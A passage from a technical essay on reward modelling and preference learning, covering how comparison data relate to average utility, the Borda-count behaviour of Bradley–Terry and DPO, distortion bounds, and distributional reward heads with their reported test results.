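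Asking can also be valuable when the mean is the best single answer. Under squared loss, 420 words is the best length to serve without asking, with an average loss of 153,600. A truthful reply would reduce that loss to zero. A model that outputs only 420 gives the right length but doesn't show how much asking would reduce the loss. Here that reduction equals the variance, so a Gaussian head that reports a mean and a standard deviation would be enough, even though a bell curve is the wrong shape.

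Asking people about their preferences can take a long time. In *Utilities as Random Variables*, Chajewska and Koller (2013) study decisions about prenatal tests, which can detect Down's syndrome but raise the risk of miscarriage. Even after simplification, their problem has 66 possible outcomes. Interviewers could obtain utilities for only about 10 an hour, so a full interview would take more than six hours, and people's answers become inconsistent as they tire. Chajewska and Koller therefore learn a distribution over utility functions from earlier patients. It is a mixture of Gaussians, like Bishop's, in which each component represents a group of people with similar values. A new patient then needs to answer far fewer questions.

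*Making Rational Decisions Using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes a program that uses such a distribution to decide when to stop asking questions. It stops once the expected loss from its recommendation falls below a threshold. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to reward models. Its model infers a distribution over a user's type from a few comparisons. In simulated robotics tasks, the model uses this distribution to choose the next comparison, so that it can adapt to the user with fewer of them.

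One question is enough in the 100-or-900-word example only because there are just two kinds of user. The general problem can be much harder. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) considers two people who each find an option either acceptable or not, and who never object to having more of any good feature. It proves that if nothing else is known about their utilities, finding the option with the highest total utility can require an amount of information that grows exponentially with the number of features. The paper therefore restricts itself to linear utilities, in which each feature has a fixed weight.

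A separate obstacle is that the exact value of information is extremely demanding to compute, according to *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015). The paper's review of earlier Bayesian methods includes a shortcut, which is to ask the user to compare two options, the one with the highest expected utility and the one with the highest expected regret if passed over. Even the shortcut needs a distribution over utility functions, because the expected regret depends on how likely each function is.

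### Other decisions that need more than the mean

The divided population and the uniform one have the same mean utilities, but they also differ in other situations. Suppose, for example, that the program can offer a third option, a short answer followed by an outline of the rest, and that this option is worth 0.5 to everyone.

- Abstaining: a program that passes the request to a human expert gains more when users are divided, because the expert can find out which length this user wants.
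- Risk aversion: in the divided population, a plain 100-word answer has a mean utility of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49. A lower confidence bound equal to the mean minus half a standard deviation gives it 0.36, so a cautious program chooses the outline at 0.5.
- Aggregation rules other than the mean: a program that maximises the utility of the worst-off group also chooses the outline, since 100 words leaves 40% of users with nothing.
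- Later evidence: if a user from the divided population complains about a short answer, the next one should be long, whereas in the uniform population it should still be short. Over ten requests from one user, starting short and switching after a complaint satisfies a user from the divided population 9.6 times on average, and never switching does so 6 times.

A designer who knows the rule in advance could still train a model to output one score per answer, such as the lower confidence bound. The program would need the distribution only to compute that score. The advantage of a full distribution in such cases is that the designer can change the rule later, for example when a product meant for casual questions starts being used in a hospital.

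There is a serious objection to using the worst-off rule with models trained on comparisons. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that comparisons reveal only differences between scores. Adding 10 to every score of the users who want long answers leaves their predicted choices unchanged, but it makes the other group the worst off whatever the program does. The worst-off rule then chooses 100 words, and the outline loses its advantage. They prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of the groups' scores, possibly plus a constant, avoids this problem, and the natural choice is the average. This excludes both the worst-off rule and Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' utilities together.

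The theorem is about what comparisons can support, and it doesn't show that the average is fair. If the utilities have a meaningful zero, as they do when 0 means discontented and 1 means content, a designer can't add 10 to one group's utilities without changing their meaning, so the worst-off rule is well defined.

The theorem also does not show that existing methods find the average. Shirali and colleagues analyse direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When users' preferences differ, the scores implied by DPO rank answers by their Borda count, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers an answer to a random alternative in the data, so the top-ranked answer can depend on which alternatives the data includes.

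Suppose annotators always choose the answer closer to their ideal length. Between answers of 100 and 420 words, 60% choose 100, and the other 40%, who want 900 words, choose 420. Now add answers of 1,500 words. Everyone prefers 420 words to 1,500, but the annotators who want 900 prefer 1,500 to 100 because it is closer. If half of the alternatives in the data have 1,500 words and a quarter each have 100 and 420, the Borda count (the average win rate against these alternatives, counting a tie as half a win) is 57.5% for 100 words and 72.5% for 420. The 420-word compromise now ranks first, although the annotators' preferences haven't changed and it may satisfy none of them.

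### One wide peak and one rare peak

Several peaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for a full distribution to be useful. Suppose the users' ideal lengths form one wide peak, with the share who want each length rising steadily from zero at 100 words to a maximum at 500, then falling steadily to zero at 900. The mean, median and mode are all 500, which is also the best single answer with the 150-word tolerance. It satisfies 61% of users, almost the same as the best answer for the divided population. If the program can ask for the exact length, and asking subtracts 0.1 from the value of the result, asking is again worth 0.9. Asking only whether the user wants more or less than 500 words is still worth 0.84 after the same deduction, because an answer of 350 or 650 words then satisfies 94% of each half.

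Two peaks explain why the mean can be a bad answer, but the value of asking depends on how widely people's ideals vary compared with what they will tolerate. If users accepted anything within 400 words of their ideal, a 500-word answer would satisfy them all, and the program could ignore the spread. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* similarly points out that if an outcome can't occur, its utility has no bearing on the decision, however uncertain the program is about that utility.

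Catastrophic losses to a small group are a harder test. Suppose a short answer about a medicine leaves out a warning. Its utility is 1 for 99% of users and −1,000 for the 1% for whom the medicine is dangerous. A version with the warning has a utility of 0.9 for everyone. The mean utility of the short answer is 0.99 − 10 = −9.01, so the mean correctly selects the version with the warning. The median and mode of the short answer's utility are both 1, so either would select the answer without the warning. If the utilities are right, the mean is enough to make this choice without the full distribution.

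The utilities are unlikely to be right if they come from ordinary preference data. On a scale from 1 to 5, a harmed user can't give less than a 1. If 1% of users are harmed and give the answer without the warning a 1, while everyone else gives it a 5, its average is 4.96, and it beats the safer version even if everyone rates that a 4. Comparisons don't record the severity of the harm either. If 99% of users choose the answer without the warning, the Bradley–Terry gap is ln 99, or about 4.6, in its favour, whether the other 1% are mildly annoyed or in hospital. Poddar and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reward model failed to account for severe harm to a minority because the majority weakly preferred the harmful outcome.

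A full distribution of ratings would show a small peak at 1, but it wouldn't show how bad a 1 is. It might not show the peak at all, since a sample of 100 users has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the group. With a loss of 1,000, the warning is worth including whenever the group makes up more than about 1 user in 10,000, a share that a preference dataset is unlikely to measure reliably. A designer who knows about the danger from another source can include the warning anyway. Asking each user about their health first, with a penalty of 0.1 for the question, would be worth 0.899, slightly less than the 0.9 from giving everyone the warning.

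## What preference data can and cannot determine

A designer can give a model a head that outputs a distribution and train it with a proper loss, but the data may not determine that distribution. Where they don't, the distribution depends partly on assumptions, and the output doesn't show which parts came from the data and which from the assumptions.

### Two populations with one win rate

Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons. This could be entirely noise, with every person choosing A 60% of the time. It could also be entirely disagreement, with 60% of people always choosing A and 40% always choosing B. If each person makes one comparison and the labels are anonymous, both populations produce the same distribution of labels, so engineers can't distinguish them however many labels they collect. Any loss computed on single labels also has the same average for both populations, so the same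 model output minimizes it in either case.

A Bayesian model has the same limitation. Suppose it starts by giving the divided population and the noisy population a probability of 50% each. Each label has the same probability under both populations, so Bayes' rule leaves them at 50% even after a million labels. If the designer had started with 90% and 10%, those numbers wouldn't have changed either. The distribution the model returns over the two populations is therefore the one the designer chose. That choice matters because asking "short or long?" before answering was worthwhile for the divided population but not for the noisy one.

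Asking the same people twice separates the two. If the spread is noise, a person picks A both times with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If it is disagreement, 60% of people do. Shirali and colleagues use the general version of this calculation, in which the variance of people's individual chances of choosing A is

P(same person picks A twice) − P(A)²

This gives 0.36 − 0.36 = 0 for the noisy population and 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24 for the divided one. Annotator identities help for the same reason, because they show which labels came from the same person. If each annotator gives only one label, identities can't link any labels to each other, although a recorded trait such as income might still explain part of the split.

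The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are independent. If annotators remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent, a noisy population will look divided. A population whose tastes change with the day of the week will also look divided if each person answers both questions on the same day.

Two answers per person also show only how much people differ, which isn't enough to recover the full distribution of their preferences. Suppose half of a population chooses A 40% of the time and the other half chooses it 80% of the time. In another population, 80% of people choose at random and 20% always choose A. In both populations, A has a win rate of 60% and 40% of people pick it twice. A third answer separates them only slightly, since 28.8% of people pick A three times in the first population and 30% in the second. Detecting a difference that small takes thousands of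 annotators for a single pair of options.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) states this problem in a general form. A person's utility for option a is u(a, z), where z is hidden context such as the annotator's identity, the date, the instructions the annotator was following, or a random error of judgement. The person chooses whichever option has the higher utility. The preference model never receives z, so it can learn only how often each option is chosen across all contexts. This setup uses z to represent both disagreement and noise, which fairly describes anonymous data.

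Their main theorem is that standard Bradley–Terry training then ranks options by Borda count, or average win rate, as DPO does. The reason is visible in the condition for the lowest log loss. Write r(a) for the score of option a and σ for the function that turns a gap in scores into a probability. At the best scores, every option a satisfies

average over c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = average over c of P(a preferred to c)

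The left side is the model's predicted average win rate for a, and the right side is a's average win rate in the data, which is its Borda count. The left side rises with r(a), so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each option any score.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B by 1 unit of utility, 40% prefer B to A by 10 units, and everyone chooses what they prefer. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so Bradley–Terry training scores A higher by ln 1.5 (about 0.41). But B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. If the minority preferred B by only 1 unit, everyone would make the same choices, but A's average utility would be higher by 0.2. No training method can get the ranking right in both cases, because the data are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove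 more generally that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data.

Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns not to mention the grant, even though a minority of users need it to afford college.

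It would be natural to blame majority rule for this, but the Borda count can also overrule a majority that is right. Suppose there are three options with these utilities:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

A has the highest average, and a 60% majority prefers it to B and to C. But Bradley–Terry training ranks B first, because B beats C every time and A 40% of the time, so B wins 70% of its comparisons overall and A wins 60%.

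The majority in this example could put A first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's win rate to 40% and raise C's to 50%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have an incentive to misreport in this way, in which case the labels are no longer even evidence of what each person would choose.

The Borda count has two advantages. It gives the same ranking as average utility if the hidden context adds random variation that is independent and identically distributed across options, as simple noise might be. It also limits the influence of extreme preferences, because it depends only on how each person ranks the options. An option that one person values at 10 counts no more than an option that another values at 1, if each is that person's top choice. This hurts the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that serving whichever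 group has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

There is some evidence on how often part of this problem matters in practice. Shirali and colleagues estimated the utilities of different groups of respondents for the answers to 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, then varied how often each answer appeared as an alternative. This could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top answer for 136 (9%), so most rankings were stable. Even a stable ranking can differ from the ranking by average utility. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next vehicle, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". When all answers were equally common as alternatives, the Borda count put the third answer first, although every political group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had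 the highest average utility.

### Noise as a clue to intensity

In the 1-against-10 example, people always chose the option they preferred, so their choices gave no information about how strongly they felt. If each person instead follows their own Bradley–Terry model, weaker preferences produce less consistent choices. This inconsistency gives some information about intensity, but not enough to identify the average utility. Members of the majority, who prefer A by 1 unit, choose it 73% of the time, while the minority almost never do. The overall win rate of A is then 0.6 × 73%, or 44%, and B correctly comes out ahead. But if the majority preferred A by 2 units, they would choose it 88% of the time and A would win 53% of comparisons, although average utility would still favour B by 2.8.

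This information also depends on the strong assumption that consistency measures how much a person cares. Someone might always pick the correctly spelled version of two otherwise identical answers but barely care which one they get. Because their choices are consistent, a Bradley–Terry model would assign the two versions enormously different utilities.

Shirali and colleagues prove that even if each type of user follows a separate preference model, no method can reliably learn the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. In one proof, they take any group of people, multiply all their utilities by 100, and make them 1% of a new population in which the other 99% are indifferent and choose at random. The average utilities stay the same, but 99% of the labels are now random. A larger multiplier and a proportionally smaller share bring the data as close to random as one likes, whatever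 the true ranking, so no number of comparisons is always enough.

Engineers can learn more from preference data when they have better information about the annotators. With two comparisons from each person, they can estimate how much the utility gap between two options varies from person to person, and use this to correct DPO. The correction is approximate because it uses only the variance. In a small simulation with three types of user, standard DPO favoured a compromise between the types, while the corrected version favoured the options with the highest average utility.

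If users of every type label every pair, engineers can learn the average preference exactly, given enough data. They keep only the pairs on which all the types agree. Suppose two types are equally common, and one prefers A by 1 unit while the other prefers B by 3. The first type chooses A over B with odds of e¹ to 1, and the second with odds of e⁻³ to 1. The odds that both choose A rather than both B are the product, e⁻² to 1. The logarithm is −2, and dividing it by the number of types gives −1, the average gap.

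Ignoring the comparisons on which types disagree wastes data, since these two types disagree on 71% of their comparisons. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, a loss that trains the language model directly must ignore all such comparisons if it is to reliably find the best policy. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores, which uses all the labels but requires more training and storage.

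They also tested the agreement method by fine-tuning the language model Llama-3-8B on chatbot data relabelled by three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The ordinary method, which trains a reward model on anonymous labels, already agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test cases. Training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9%. The experimenters resampled the simulated labels until all three types agreed, which would be expensive with real annotators.

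### How much average utility can be lost

The proof with the hidden population depends on utilities that can grow without limit. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) instead restrict every utility to between 0 and 1. They measure how badly a method can perform by its distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that the method might achieve only half the best possible average utility.

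Each person again follows a Bradley–Terry model, with the utility gap multiplied by the same β, the Boltzmann model's measure of consistency. With unlimited data but only one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

The proof uses a population whose comparisons contain no information about which option is best. With β = 5, suppose about 20% of people value one special option at 1 and everything else at 0, and the other 80% value the special option at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority almost always choose the special option, and the majority choose it 38% of the time because they only slightly prefer the others. Overall, every option wins exactly half of its comparisons, but the special option has an average utility of 0.20 and the others have 0.08. If there are many options, a method that can't tell them apart will almost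 certainly miss the best one and get about 40% of the available utility.

Several comparisons per person could in principle expose the minority, because the same people would keep choosing the same option. But Gölz and colleagues show that the bound still applies to any method that gives an option no more than an equal share of probability when it loses to every other option by majority vote. Most of the voting rules that theorists consider desirable, including the Borda count, meet this condition. Collecting several comparisons per person is therefore not enough unless the method also uses the information about which comparisons came from the same person.

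A method's bounds depend on whether it compresses the comparisons into a single score. RLHF does, and DPO is equivalent to it in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback instead keeps the win rate of each pair and looks for a policy, a set of probabilities over answers, that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. In the three-option example, that policy always chooses A, because A beats both B and C.

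| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lower bound on distortion for any method, achieved by Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The last column applies only if nothing limits how far the trained model can move from its starting point. Engineers usually limit that movement, and then the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with β, while the bound for Nash learning stays the same. In the bad case, an option C appears in nearly all the comparisons, but the model can hardly ever produce it. Only the order of A and B then matters, but the reward model ranks them mainly by how they do against C and can get their order wrong. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the distortion is still this bad when the compared answers are as varied as those the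 starting model produces.

These are worst cases, so they don't show that Nash learning does better on typical data. They do support the idea that designers have some freedom to choose the model's form, because the data can fill a table of pairwise win rates, which preserves information that a single score for each option loses. The table can't supply information that people's choices never contained, so Nash learning also picks A in the 1-against-10 example with no noise.

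### Why no loss on single outcomes elicits ignorance

The discussion so far has assumed unlimited data, which would leave no uncertainty about the win rates. Real models are trained on limited data. A model trained on 10,000 comparisons and a model trained on five might both predict that 60% of people prefer A, but the first prediction is more certain. To express this difference in certainty, a model needs a second-order distribution, which gives a probability to each possible win rate. The distribution should be narrow for the first model and wide for the second.

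Proper scoring rules reward a model for reporting its actual estimate of a win rate. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) concludes that there seems to be no loss that does the same for second-order distributions, which assign probabilities to possible win rates, if training compares each prediction with a single outcome. Suppose one model assigns all its probability to a win rate of 60%, while another splits it equally between 40% and 80%. Both give the next person a 60% chance of choosing A. The loss depends only on the report and on that person's choice, so any given report has the same expected loss under both distributions. Therefore, no loss can make each model's own distribution its uniquely best report. The argument has the same structure as the one about the two populations, with possible win rates in place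 of people.

In practice, engineers have trained second-order models anyway. A common approach averages an ordinary loss over the win rates that the model considers possible. With squared error, if the report has mean m and variance v and the true win rate is q, the expected loss is

(m − q)² + q(1 − q) + v

This loss is lowest when m = q and v = 0, so it favors complete certainty however little data the model was trained on. To prevent that, engineers add a penalty for moving away from a uniform second-order distribution. They choose the weight on this penalty, which largely determines how much second-order uncertainty the model outputs.

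Bengs and colleagues observe that a second-order distribution, unlike a win rate, has no ground truth. The correct amount of ignorance depends on the evidence a model has, so it is not a fact about the people whose preferences the model predicts. One possible remedy is to train a model to predict how much its estimate will change after it sees more data. This target uses more than one outcome, so the impossibility result does not cover it, but it isn't clear how to do this without bias.

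Bayesian updating avoids the problem because it calculates the second-order distribution without needing a loss that rewards it. If every win rate is equally likely at the start, three choices of A and two of B give a distribution with a mean of 57% and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. After 6,000 choices of A and 4,000 of B, the mean is 60% and the standard deviation is half a point. The starting distribution is also an assumption, but its influence shrinks as data accumulate. The data provide no evidence about whether the population is noisy or divided, so collecting more doesn't reduce the influence of the starting assumption on that choice.

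### What ensembles measure

A Bayesian neural network applies the same idea to the weights of a network. It starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights, updates it on the training data, and measures how much the predictions vary across the weights that remain plausible. An exact calculation is impossible for large networks, so researchers use approximations. A simpler method is an ensemble, in which engineers train perhaps a dozen networks on the same task, with different random starting weights or different parts of the data, and use the spread of their outputs to measure uncertainty. This takes about a dozen times as much computation as training and running one network.

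Both methods measure ignorance, but people often mistake the result for total uncertainty. Suppose a coin lands heads 51% of the time, and engineers train each member of an ensemble to predict heads or tails for the next toss. With enough data, every member predicts heads. The ensemble correctly shows no spread, because there is no ignorance about which prediction is better, but the toss is still almost completely unpredictable. If the members instead output the probability of heads, they all output 51%. That number reflects the randomness, and there is still no spread between members.

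A population that prefers A to B by 51 to 49 is like a slightly biased coin. If the reward models in an ensemble are trained on enough comparisons, they will all score A about 0.04 higher than B. A designer would be wrong to take these matching scores as a sign that people agree, because the population is almost evenly split.

The models in an ensemble can also agree on something the data don't determine. In the 1-against-10 example, every Bradley–Terry model trained on enough comparisons scores A higher by 0.41, yet the comparisons don't determine whether A or B has the higher average utility. The models agree because they all use the same loss and therefore make the same assumption about what the data leave open. Training more models, or adding more comparisons of the same kind, would only make the agreement look more convincing. To expose the uncertainty, a designer would have to include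 models with different assumptions, such as one that treats variation in the comparisons as noise and another that treats it as disagreement between people, and then decide how much weight to give each.

This problem also arises more broadly for anyone who wants an AI system to be uncertain about human values. Predictive spread and ensemble spread measure how far a model's answer might be from the correct one, so using them assumes that the training task has a correct answer. Human values don't come with correct labels. Annotators provide clicks, and someone has to decide what the clicks are evidence of. Engineers who look for a representation of values inside a larger network also have to decide which training method and which way of locating the representation to trust. An ensemble trained with one recipe holds these decisions fixed, so its spread leaves out uncertainty about them. That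 uncertainty is like hearing every word of an ambiguous instruction clearly and still not knowing what the speaker meant. It isn't yet clear how to measure it, or even what a correct measure would be.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

This kind of ambiguity remains even with a complete record of the behaviour of one fully informed person. In the Boltzmann model, behaviour depends only on the product of β and expected utility, so a person with β = 2 and a utility gap of 1 between two options behaves exactly like a person with β = 1 and a gap of 2. If β can be negative, a person with β = 1 who chooses well behaves the same as a person with β = −1 who has the opposite preferences and reliably chooses badly.

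*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) extends this point to all models of choice. It describes a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and many pairs of reward function and planner would produce the same behaviour. Suppose an annotator tends to choose longer answers late in the day. She might want longer answers then and choose perfectly, want shorter ones and choose as badly as possible, or want nothing in particular and click on the longer text out of habit. All three explanations predict the same choices for every comparison she will ever make, so asking her the same question again or recording her identity can't show which is correct.

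Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity, which scientists often use to choose between theories that fit equally well, doesn't help here. Explanations that treat a person as a perfect planner, a perfectly bad one or someone with no preferences are about as simple as a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic account, with moderately stable wants and a particular set of biases, is likely to be more complicated, so preferring the simplest explanation could mean rejecting it.

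Designers can easily dismiss extreme explanations, such as that annotators always choose what they hate. It is harder to choose between two plausible explanations. Alice, for example, may study at the last minute because she likes stress or because she neglects the future. She might say the next day that she wishes she had started earlier, but this settles the question only if the designer assumes that her regret is a better guide to what she wants than her delay.

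## Reward models with different outputs compared

Despite these limits on what preference data can show, engineers have built reward models that return a single score, a bell curve, a set of probabilities, a list of quantiles or a batch of random samples. All of these models use much the same base, a language model without its last layer, so in practice designers have chosen the output type. Every output type in this table except the last still rules out some distribution shapes before training starts.

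| Head | Output for one answer | Usual loss | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | One score | Bradley–Terry log loss, or squared error on ratings | Any spread |
| Gaussian | A mean and a standard deviation | Log loss | Two peaks, or a lopsided one |
| Categorical | A probability for each of several fixed scores | Log loss | Anything finer than the gap between scores |
| Quantile | The scores at fixed percentages | Pinball loss | Groups smaller than the gap between percentages |
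| Diffusion | Random samples | Squared error on added noise | Nothing in principle |

### Scalar heads

ArmoRM, a scalar model from 2024, scores each answer on 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence, and then combines the scores. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) describes how squared error fits the attribute scores to ratings and a second network then learns from comparisons how much weight to give each attribute. Although the separate scores can show that an answer is helpful but unsafe, they can't show that people disagree about how helpful it is, because squared error reduces helpfulness ratings of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 to their mean, 2.6.

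A different loss can put some information about disagreement into a scalar model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) used the language model Llama-3 70B to simulate ten votes on each training pair. They converted the votes into a margin m, which is 1 when the votes are unanimous and 0 when they split evenly. Their loss is −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻ − m), so training pushes the two scores further apart when the votes agree.

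To test the model, three annotators estimated how many people in ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs. For the 106 pairs whose prompts have several correct answers, the correlation between the model's predictions and these estimates rose from 0.57 to 0.63. For the other 44 pairs it stayed at 0.80. The gain is small and comes from only 106 pairs, and both the margins and the estimates are guesses about what other people would choose.

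The margin also makes the loss improper. Votes of eight to two give a margin of 0.6. If 80% of people prefer A, the gap that minimizes the loss corresponds to a probability of 86%.

### Gaussian heads

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning in 2023 as a way to detect hidden context. One version of it gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s. The model treats the utilities of two answers as independent draws from their bell curves, so

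P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Training uses log loss on this probability.

Such a model can learn about spread from comparisons because a divisive answer beats some good answers and loses to some bad ones. Suppose one answer has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. A second answer with a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation would beat it 8% of the time, but with a standard deviation of 3, the second answer would win 26% of the time.

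The assumption of independent draws is doubtful, however, because the same person judges both answers. Suppose half of people would rate A at 3 and B at 2, while the other half would rate A at 5 and B at 4. Independent draws from these ratings would put A ahead only 75% of the time, but everyone prefers A. To fit the comparisons, the model has to learn two bell curves that hardly overlap, and these don't show the split in the ratings.

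Ratings avoid this problem because each one is about a single answer. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, trained a Gaussian head called URM on HelpSteer2, a dataset that rates answers on several attributes, and compared two losses. Log loss is lowest when both the mean and the standard deviation are right. The other loss is the squared distance between the rating and a random score drawn from the bell curve. Like the averaged squared error of second-order models, it pushes the model towards zero spread.

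That alternative nevertheless gave better results on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of answers. Lou and colleagues started from two existing scalar reward models, FsfairX and Skywork, and also used the same ratings to train an ordinary head without any spread.

| Head | Starting from FsfairX | Starting from Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Original scalar model | 84.4 | 92.5 |
| New head without spread | 88.3 | 92.0 |
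| Gaussian, log loss | 87.6 | 91.7 |
| Gaussian, sampled squared error | 89.9 | 92.9 |

Lou and colleagues credit URM's performance to modelling preferences as distributions. Their comparison gives little support for this, because the Gaussian head with the loss that rewards a correct spread did worse than the head with no spread. The random draws may have worked as regularisation. The new head without spread had already gained 3.9 of the 5.5 points that URM gained over FsfairX.

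### Categorical heads

The other version of distributional preference learning fixes a set of evenly spaced utilities and outputs a probability for each. To predict a comparison between A and B, it adds up the probabilities of all the pairs of utilities in which A's is higher, and counts ties as half. According to Dorka, another model from 2024, the Distributional Preference Reward Model, uses an optimal transport loss, which depends on how far probability would have to move to match the target distribution.

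A categorical head can put probability at both ends of a scale, but comparisons may not show where the peaks belong. For example, if some people rate an answer 1 and the rest rate it 5, it beats an answer that everyone rates 2 just as often as it would if the rest had rated it 3. The model could distinguish the two cases only from comparisons with an answer rated between 3 and 5, or with one whose ratings are spread out.

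### Tests of distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on an Anthropic dataset where the hidden context is the instruction annotators followed. Annotators had labelled half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was less harmful. When engineers combine the halves, the model's input doesn't include which instruction applied to a given pair.

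To measure the effect, they adapted r², a standard statistic from regression:

r² = variance of the answers' means / (variance of the answers' means + average variance within an answer)

A lower r² means that more of the variation comes from factors missing from the model's input. With the Gaussian head, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. With the categorical head, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both heads therefore detected the mixture without any information about the instructions.

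The value of r² is harder to interpret, because the same helpfulness data gave 0.89 with one head and 0.63 with the other. It is useful for comparing datasets with the same head, but it doesn't measure how much people disagree, since noise in one person's judgments also lowers it.

The experimenters also asked whether the spread could help a model avoid harmful answers. They collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and paired each prompt with a safe answer and a harmful one. They counted how often each model scored the harmful answer higher. For the distributional models, they tried ranking answers by the 1% quantile, a cautious score close to the bottom of the distribution.

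| Model trained on the combined data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian, ordinary score | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ordinary score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

With ordinary scoring, both distributional heads scored harmful answers above harmless ones more often than the scalar model did. The improvement came entirely from the cautious scoring rule. The rule suits this task because a harmful answer to a trick prompt is often good under the helpfulness instruction and bad under the harmlessness one, so the model gives it a wide spread of scores.

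A scalar model trained only on the harmlessness half scored the harmful answer higher 3.7% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 49.5%, no better than guessing. If engineers have a record of which instruction each annotator followed, they can train two models and combine them explicitly. Distributional preference learning is for cases where nobody kept such a record. The experiment scored existing answers and did not train a chatbot on the cautious scores.

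### Quantile heads

Dorka's Quantile Reward Model (QRM) learns from ratings. For each attribute, it has several small linear layers on top of a frozen network, and pinball loss trains each layer to output a different quantile. If the ratings are 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, the quantiles at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% are also 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, so the outputs can show that the ratings are split between low and high.

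A reward model that predicts the quantiles from 5% to 95% would miss a small group of people who disagree with the rest. If 1% of people rate an answer 1 and everyone else rates it 5, all of those quantiles are 5. Because each quantile has its own layer, the model can also predict a 30% quantile that is higher than the 50% one, a fault that *Diffusion Reward Models* criticises.

QRM can also remove peaks when it combines attributes. Dorka describes the final output as a mixture of the attributes' distributions, but the formula averages their quantiles. Suppose everyone rates an answer 5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and the attributes have equal weights. A mixture would have one peak at 5 and another at 1. The averaged quantiles are all 3, so the output has a single peak at 3, which matches neither attribute.

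Averaging quantiles is correct for a weighted total if the people who give the lowest ratings on one attribute also give the lowest on the others. If an answer divides people on helpfulness alone, the output will still have two peaks. But averaging quantiles can't represent a conflict between attributes, which was the hidden context in the Anthropic data.

On RewardBench, QRM scored 91.2, compared with 90.8 for ArmoRM and 83.6 for a Bradley–Terry model of the same size. ArmoRM is the closest comparison because it also learns from attribute ratings, and QRM scored only 0.4 points higher. The scores for QRM and ArmoRM both come from point estimates, so the test doesn't use the spread of QRM's output.

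Dorka also used the quantiles to train a language model on a risk-averse score, the average of −exp(−λr) over the distribution of scores r. With λ = 1, an answer with ratings of 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, whose mean is 2.6, gets the same risk-averse score as an answer always rated 1.5. Dorka reports that the resulting model gave fewer extremely bad answers.

### How a diffusion head works

*Diffusion Reward Models*, published in September 2026, applies the technique that image generators use to turn random noise into pictures, but here the head turns the noise into ratings. The head has about 12 million parameters and sits on a frozen 7.5-billion-parameter network taken from FsfairX. The main version, DRM-Multi, learned from the 569,000 examples that its developers had collected from ArmoRM's training data. Each example has ratings for some of the 19 attributes.

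Training repeats three steps:

1. The frozen network converts a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers, h.
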